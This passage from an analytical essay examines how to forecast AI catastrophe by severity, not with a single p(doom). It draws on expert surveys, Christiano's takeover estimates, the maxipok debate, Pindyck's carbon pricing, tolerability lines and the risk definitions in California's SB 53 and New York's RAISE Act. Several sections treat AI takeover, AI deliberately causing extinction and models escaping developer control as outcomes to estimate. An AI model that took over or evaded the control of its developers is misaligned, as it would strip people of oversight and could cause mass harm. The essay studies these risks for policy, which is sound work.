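At a participant's suggestion, the researchers also asked everyone about 11 mutually exclusive outcomes by 2100, six of them clearly bad. Two of the six used "average life evaluation", people's rating of their own lives from 0 to 10, as measured for the World Happiness Report. The threshold was a score below 4 in the median country. At the time, the median country was Bolivia, with a score of 5.7.

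| Median probability by 2100 | Concerned group | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| People use AI to cause extinction | 0.5% | 0.03% |
| AI causes extinction intentionally | 12% | 0.02% |
| AI causes extinction by accident or as a side effect | 3% | 0.01% |
| Population falls below half its 2023 level, without extinction | 5% | 1% |
| Life evaluation below 4, mainly because people use AI to do harm | 2% | 4% |
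| Life evaluation below 4, mainly because of AI itself | 1% | 2.5% |
| Any of these | 35% | 7.6% |

The sceptics' medians for the two outcomes with very low wellbeing add up to 6.5%, over a hundred times the total for their three extinction outcomes. The concerned group's total for the same two low-wellbeing outcomes is about a fifth of its total for extinction. Sums of medians are rough, and these come from at most 11 people, but the two groups were clearly worried about different things. The sceptics gave a higher probability than the concerned group to the outcome that included a global surveillance state.

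The list also has gaps. An outcome where half of humanity dies goes in the fourth row whether the survivors are happy or miserable. The low-wellbeing rows have no minimum duration, so a bad decade could count the same as a permanent dystopia. Life evaluations may mislead under a dictatorship, because frightened people might not answer honestly and others might have learned to be content.

Rosenberg and colleagues did ask when one of the six outcomes would happen.

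| One of the six bad outcomes | Concerned group | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| Not in the next 1,000 years | 60% | 70% |

Participants also gave the year by which they expected AI to have displaced humans as the main force shaping the future, with at least as much power over people as people had over other species in 2023. The question did not assume that this would be bad, and some participants noted that it might be welcome. The median answer was 2045 in the concerned group and 2450 among the sceptics, though three sceptics answered "never".

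Loss of political freedom is easier to measure country by country. In LEAP's ninth wave, the Forecasting Research Institute asked how many of the world's ten largest economies the Economist Intelligence Unit's Democracy Index would classify as authoritarian in 2040. Two of them, China and Russia, are classified that way now. The median expert expected little change, but gave about a 25% chance of four or more authoritarian countries, and a 5% chance of five or more, if AI progress is rapid.

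These are two points on an exceedance curve for lost democracy, with a date and an outside source to settle them. The curve counts countries, so India turning authoritarian would count the same as Canada doing so. An authoritarian state could also raise the count by growing into the top ten. The question covers a single year, so it doesn't measure lock-in. A country classified as authoritarian in 2040 might hold free elections in 2045.

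Paul Christiano published the clearest separate estimates for death and lasting damage in 2023. He gave a 22% probability of an AI takeover, a 20% probability that most humans die within ten years of the creation of powerful AI, and a 46% probability that humanity irreversibly damages its future in that period. He also gave the parts that make up each total, which *Graphical Representations of Paul Christiano's Doom Model* shows in a diagram. The takeover figure, for example, consists of 15% for systems that humans build and 7% for smarter systems that those systems build.

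| | Most people die within ten years | Most people survive those years |
|---|---|---|
| AI takeover | 11% | 11% |
| No takeover, but irreversible damage | 9% | 15% |
| No irreversible damage | | 54% |

The 9% includes more destructive wars and terrorism, and the 15% includes permanent dystopias and unwise commitments. Most people are still alive after ten years in 26 of the 46 percentage points that Christiano gave to a ruined future, so a survey that asked only about mass death would have missed more than half of that risk. Depending on how doom is defined, the same beliefs give a p(doom) of 20%, 22% or 46%. Christiano warned that these were best guesses that changed from day to day. The estimates don't cover how bad life would be for the survivors, which could range from comfort without power to constant torture.

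### Keeping ethics out of the forecast

Scales of value and exchange rates require experts to make moral judgements. AI experts have no special authority on whether a century of tyranny is worse than a billion deaths, or on how much people who haven't been born yet should count. The answers are also hard to interpret, because people who disagree about both the facts and the ethics can get similar results. In the example above, a person who is sure the dictatorship will fall within 30 years, and thinks it makes life half as good, gets an expected loss of 1.5%. Another person, who gives it a 20% chance of lasting 1,000 years but thinks it makes life only 5% worse, gets 1.1%.

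The usual approach is to collect estimates of probability separately from judgements of severity. Forecasters estimate the probability of each outcome, described in factual terms such as deaths, life evaluations and years. Other people, such as members of the public or elected officials, decide how bad each outcome would be. An analyst then combines the probabilities with several sets of severity weights and publishes all the results, so that readers can see which conclusions depend on the weights.

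When they have the chance, people already judge how likely a catastrophe is separately from how to respond to it. One sceptic in the adversarial collaboration wrote that a 1% chance of 60% of humanity dying should lead to the same policy response as a 25% chance. The sceptic almost entirely agreed with the concerned group about what to do, despite disagreeing sharply about the probability.

Values still influence which facts the researchers ask about. A future in which AI took control of the world would count among the best of the 11 listed outcomes if people rated their lives above 8 out of 10 and the population held up. Ord might call the same future an existential catastrophe. If the researchers also asked whether people could still remove whoever or whatever governs them, forecasters could cover such cases without having to decide whether they are catastrophes.

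## Would a full distribution change which risks come first?

Collecting a severity distribution, along with separate judgements of how bad each outcome would be, takes much more work than asking for one p(doom). The extra work is worthwhile if it could change what people do, for example which risk a funder tries to reduce first.

### Three projects

In this invented example, a funder worries about three outcomes. The funder measures each loss as a share of the future's value, so extinction has a loss of 1. The funder isn't sure how bad a locked-in dystopia would be and calls its loss $w$. Three equally costly projects would each cut the probability of one outcome by a tenth.

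| Outcome | Probability | Loss | Fall in expected loss from the project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recoverable catastrophe | 6% | 0.05 | 0.0003 |
| Locked-in dystopia | 5% | $w$ | 0.005$w$ |
| Extinction | 2% | 1 | 0.002 |

The dystopia project does the most good if 0.005$w$ is more than 0.002, so $w$ must be above 0.4. It does the least good if $w$ is below 0.06. In the earlier example, a dictatorship made life half as good for 1,000 years, and that 50% loss is enough to put the dystopia project first. If the dictatorship made life only 5% worse, the project would come last.

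A funder who reported "7% doom" for the last two outcomes together would hide all this. Someone who gave dystopia 2% and extinction 5% would also report 7%, but would put dystopia first only if it were more than two and a half times as bad as extinction. Listeners may also mistake the 7% for the chance that everyone dies, which MacAskill considers a common confusion.

Learning more about $w$ could be valuable. Suppose the funder thinks $w$ is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.9. The average is 0.5, so the dystopia project looks best, with an expected gain of 0.0025. But if the funder could learn the true value before choosing, they would pick the extinction project when $w$ is 0.1 and the dystopia project when it is 0.9. The expected gain would then be 0.00325, or 30% more.

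Even a perfect severity distribution wouldn't settle the order, because projects differ in cost and in how much they achieve. If project $i$ costs $c_i$ and cuts the probability $p_i$ of an outcome with loss $L_i$ by a fraction $f_i$, then

$$\text{gain per dollar} = \frac{p_i f_i L_i}{c_i}$$

A severity distribution helps estimate $p_i$ and $L_i$, but not $f_i$ or $c_i$. If the dystopia project cost twice as much as the others, it would come first only if $w$ were above 0.8. If the extinction project could cut the probability of extinction by a quarter instead of a tenth, the dystopia project would come first only if dystopia were worse than extinction. The project against recoverable catastrophes would match the original extinction project if it cost about a seventh as much.

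Shared causes can also change which risk comes first. Suppose half the chance of dystopia comes from the same failures to control AI that could cause extinction, and the extinction project makes all such failures a tenth less likely. Its gain is 0.002 + 0.0025$w$, and the dystopia project has the larger gain only if $w$ is above 0.8. A project could also prevent extinction by making dystopia more likely. If every extinction it prevented became a dystopia instead, its gain would be only 0.002(1 − $w$).

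### When one number is enough

Under Bostrom's "maxipok" rule, the funder could skip most of these calculations. The rule is that people who want to do good impartially should maximize the probability of an "OK outcome", which is any outcome without an existential catastrophe. If the dystopia counts as an existential catastrophe, the funder only has to compare how much each project lowers p(doom). The dystopia project lowers it by 0.5 percentage points and the extinction project by 0.2, so the dystopia project comes first whatever $w$ is.

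This is a good guide if nearly all likely futures are either very good or nearly worthless. Then $w$ is close to 1, and the loss from a recoverable catastrophe is close to zero. Bostrom accepted that the concept of existential risk is less useful if the value of likely futures varies continuously.

William MacAskill and Guive Assadi's *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), a paper from the research group Forethought, argues that it probably does vary. The paper divides the benefit of an action into two parts. Let $P$ be the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe and $K$ the expected value of the future if humanity avoids it, and treat a catastrophe as having a value of zero. If an action changes these from $P_b$ and $K_b$ to $P_x$ and $K_x$, the benefit is

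$$(P_x - P_b)K_b + P_x(K_x - K_b)$$

The first term is the benefit from making catastrophe less likely, and the second is the benefit from making the surviving future better. Maxipok uses only the first term.

MacAskill and Assadi imagine a world government that would remove a 1% risk of extinction from bioterrorism, but would lock in more authoritarian control and permanently make the future 5% less valuable. If the future would otherwise be worth 1, removing the risk adds 0.01 and the lock-in subtracts 0.05. The world government would do more harm than good, but under maxipok it would still be the right choice. If the extinction risk were above 5%, it would be worth having, so the decision depends on both the probability of the catastrophe and the value of the future if the catastrophe is avoided.

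### How much could surviving futures differ?

MacAskill and Assadi consider several reasons to think that futures fall into two groups. Bostrom suggested that any sufficiently good civilization might gradually approach the best possible one. People might work out what is right over time and, once they had satisfied their selfish wants, spend the rest of their wealth on doing good. MacAskill and Assadi reply that an immortal dictator might never care about morality, or might avoid arguments that could change their mind. Others might have selfish wants that no amount of wealth satisfies, or spend their wealth on mistaken ideals, such as building endless temples to a favourite god.

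There may also be a low limit on how good a future can be. A world of 100 billion free and happy people might already be nearly as good as any future could be. Few people would swap it for a 0.1% chance of something better and a 99.9% chance of painless extinction. But there seems to be no similar limit on how bad a future can be, since more suffering always makes it worse. Some bad futures could then be much worse than others, and $w$ could be far above 1.

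The best use of resources might also be thousands of times better than almost any other. Any future in which no one pursued it would then be close to worthless by comparison. MacAskill and Assadi are undecided about this. They cite a survey in which more than half of respondents said their most intense experience was at least twice as intense as their second most intense. But perceptions such as brightness grow with the logarithm of the stimulus, which suggests a smaller range. Neither finding is much evidence about the far future.

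Even if one use of resources is vastly better than the rest, different groups may control different parts of the future. If groups that pursue the best use control 30% of all resources, the future has about 30% of its possible value, which is neither very good nor worthless. Changing that share could matter a great deal even if it prevents no existential catastrophe.

Suppose the funder also considered a fourth outcome, a 30% chance of a mild but permanent loss of 10% of the future's value. Its expected loss would be 0.03, compared with 0.02 for extinction, and cutting its probability by a tenth would gain 0.003. It would rank ahead of extinction, although hardly anyone would include it in p(doom).

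Another defence of maxipok is that the effects of anything short of an existential catastrophe eventually fade. MacAskill and Assadi think some form of lock-in this century is at least as likely as extinction, so smaller losses could also last. They add that if only the end of civilization had permanent effects, the right rule would be narrower than maxipok. That rule would give no special priority to preventing AI from killing everyone, because AI could carry on the civilization humans started.

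### Is maxipok still a good rule of thumb?

Owen Cotton-Barratt, replying to the forum post *Against Maxipok*, objects that maxipok can't be true or false because, as Bostrom had said, it is only a rule of thumb. It should be judged by how often it gives good advice compared with other rules, so one case in which it fails doesn't show that another rule would do better overall. MacAskill and Assadi suggest alternatives, such as laws that expire unless governments renew them and a temporary ban on claiming resources in space, but Cotton-Barratt replies that they haven't shown that pursuing these would do more good than following maxipok.

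Cotton-Barratt also finds a weaker version of the two-group view more plausible. In this version, most of the harmful lock-ins would leave less than 10% of the value the future could otherwise have had, so they would count as existential catastrophes. In the example, $w$ is then usually above 0.9, so the funder can follow maxipok without estimating $w$ exactly.

Another reader argues that maxipok is easier for rivals to agree on. The United States, China and Russia might all agree not to end the world but would find it much harder to agree on which values to lock in.

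A third reply is that dividing the future among very many groups could make its total value more predictable. If 1,000 territories each had an independent 50% chance of being excellent and were otherwise worthless, the share of excellent ones would almost always be between 47% and 53%. Surviving until the division would then matter most. But this assumes the territories turn out independently. If most of them inherited their values from the same few founders or AI systems, nearly all of them could turn out well or badly together.

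These replies make a reasonable case for maxipok as a starting point for people who care mainly about the very long run. They don't help someone who cares mostly about the next few decades, for whom a million deaths, a billion deaths and extinction are very different losses.

### A carbon price that depends on the tail

Climate economics has an example of how a severity distribution can affect policy. Governments use the "social cost of carbon", the harm from emitting a ton of carbon dioxide, to decide which climate policies are worth their cost. The US government had put it at about $40. Pindyck (2018), in *The Social Cost of Carbon Revisited*, calculated the social cost of carbon from experts' beliefs about extreme losses instead of a detailed climate model.

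In 2016, Pindyck emailed 6,833 people who had written highly cited climate research. He asked them for the probability that, without new policies, climate change would lower world GDP in 50 years by at least 2%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50%. The answers are five points on an exceedance curve. He also asked how fast emissions would have to fall to prevent a loss of 20% or more, and how much less a future dollar should count than a present one.

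Pindyck fitted a curve to the probabilities and calculated the expected loss of GDP, then recalculated it with losses of 20% or more removed. The difference, summed over future years, is the benefit of preventing an extreme loss. Dividing that benefit by the total emissions cut needed gives a price per ton.

In one illustration, dividing a benefit of $89 trillion by a cut of 1.1 trillion tons gives a price of $81 per ton. In a related calculation, an expert who assigns a 9% chance to a loss of at least 20% supports a price of $124. If the expert assigns no chance to such losses, the price falls to $55.

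Using the answers of 534 experts, Pindyck got a price of $209 to $295 per ton, depending on the type of curve, though the curves fitted the answers about equally well. The price fell to $67 to $86 when he kept only experts who were fairly confident in their probabilities and removed more of the outlying answers. A policy that costs $60 per ton would fail a cost-benefit test at a price of $40 but pass at any of these prices.

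Some of the gap between Pindyck's figure and the official one arises because the official figure measured the harm from one extra ton, while Pindyck's was an average over a very large cut. Comparing the distribution with the same experts' best guesses is a better test of what it adds. On average, they thought the most likely loss was 12% of GDP, and the fitted curves imply an expected loss of 14–16%, so best guesses alone would have given a similar expected loss. But they wouldn't have shown that removing the chance of a loss of 20% or more would reduce the expected loss to 6–7%.

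Pindyck doesn't recommend a specific price, because the experts disagreed so much. Only about 9% of those contacted gave usable answers, and people with strong views may have been more likely to reply. Some respondents may also have exaggerated to influence policy. The survey shows that the tail of a distribution can change the result of a policy calculation, but not that any government changed its policy because of the survey.

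### What AI safety leaders would fund

For AI, there is some evidence that people's priorities depend on more than p(doom). In February 2026, organizers surveyed people due to attend the Summit on Existential Security, a meeting of leaders in AI safety and existential risk. The 59 who agreed to share their answers gave a median probability of 25% for human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100. The mean was 34%, and answers ranged from 5% to 95%.

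The question combined outcomes that respondents considered very different. One respondent put the chance of extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, which they thought might not make the future bad. Another didn't count a future in which people deliberately handed control to AI systems that kept many human values. For the first respondent, $w$ could be close to zero for much of the combined probability.

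Respondents also rated whether people working on existential risks should put more or fewer resources into several areas, from −2 (much less) to +2 (much more).

| Area | Average answer |
|---|---|
| People using AI to take over, for example to set up a permanent authoritarian state | +0.78 |
| Improving futures in which humanity survives | +0.51 |
| Takeover by misaligned AI | −0.14 |

Of the 59 respondents, 43 wanted more resources for preventing human takeovers. Those who expected AI that could automate more than 90% of jobs to arrive by 2032 leaned toward spending more on misalignment, while the rest leaned toward spending less.

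The combined 25% can't explain this order, because it doesn't separate takeovers by people from takeovers by AI. But the answers don't show that respondents thought human takeovers were more likely or worse. The question was about changes to current spending, and one respondent said they focused mainly on the areas that seemed most neglected. Someone could consider misaligned AI the greatest danger and still think that work on preventing it already gets enough money.

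The sample was also small and selective, and some widely read papers that had circulated before the meeting argued for more work on human takeovers. Some respondents may have assumed a fixed budget, while others may have thought every area could grow. A better test would have people divide a fixed budget, give a probability and a loss for each outcome, and then divide the budget again. If the two allocations were nearly the same, the extra detail would have made little difference to their decisions.

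### Limits that tighten as deaths rise

Some safety rules require more than a single probability. Regulators of dangerous industries sometimes draw a tolerability line on a graph of probability against deaths. The line gives the highest acceptable yearly probability of an accident with at least a given number of deaths, and it falls as that number rises. An industrial site passes only if its whole exceedance curve stays below the line.

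British safety regulators have treated an accident that kills at least 50 people as intolerable if its yearly chance is above 1 in 5,000. Dutch guidelines for chemical plants have lowered the limit more steeply as deaths rise, requiring an accident with ten times as many deaths to be a hundred times less likely.

The next table applies an invented line to two invented AI systems.

| Deaths in one accident | Highest acceptable yearly probability | System 1 | System 2 |
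|---|---|---|---|
| At least 10 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 500 | 1 in 5,000 |
| At least 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 20,000 |
| At least 100,000 | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 1 billion | 1 in 100,000 |

System 1 fails because small accidents are too likely, and System 2 fails because large ones are too likely. A regulator who looked only at the chance of ten deaths would approve System 2, even though it is far more likely than System 1 to cause a huge disaster.

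The slope of the line is a moral choice. On the invented line, the number of deaths times the acceptable probability is always 0.01, so ten times as many deaths are acceptable only at a tenth of the probability. The Dutch line is stricter about large accidents than their expected deaths alone would justify.

Some proposals for AI would set similar risk thresholds by limiting how much a new model may raise the probability of a stated amount of harm. Applying these thresholds would require estimates that nobody can yet make reliably, especially for the largest harms. Developers can more easily test a model's capabilities, such as whether it helps people make a biological weapon, and add safeguards when a capability passes a set level. But choosing that level still requires deciding how much risk is acceptable.

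We can't use a tolerability line to check the MIT AI Risk Initiative's claim that a 10% chance of catastrophe is intolerable, because the MIT panel didn't give separate probabilities for specific numbers of deaths.

### Fifty people or a billion dollars

The first American state laws on catastrophic AI risk each use one cut-off for harm and no numerical limit on probability. California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that an advanced model will materially contribute to either of these harms in a single incident:

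- death or serious injury to more than 50 people
- more than $1 billion in damage to, or loss of, property

The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight; or escaping the control of its developer or user.

New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, as amended, has the same cut-offs and list. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the State Legislature's published code.

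The cut-offs equate each death or serious injury with about $20 million of property damage. An incident that seriously injured 51 people and killed nobody would qualify, and so would one that killed everyone. Helping a government set up a permanent dictatorship might not qualify if no single incident caused enough injuries or damage.

A single low cut-off suits these laws, which use it to determine which risks developers have to assess and report. A risk of a million deaths is also a risk of more than 50, so the cut-off doesn't leave out larger disasters of the listed kinds. The laws don't set a limit on acceptable risk. They require large developers to publish how they identify dangerous capabilities, reduce the risks and review those risks before releasing a model. These developers also have to publish summaries of their risk assessments when they release a model.

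But both legislatures also say that developers should take care in proportion to the scale of the foreseeable risks. A developer can't do that if it knows only that a harm would pass the 50-person mark. Both laws allow, but don't require, several tiers of thresholds for judging whether a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk. A developer could go further within the existing rules by publishing its estimated probabilities of more than 50, more than 10,000 and more than a million deaths, with separate figures for property damage.
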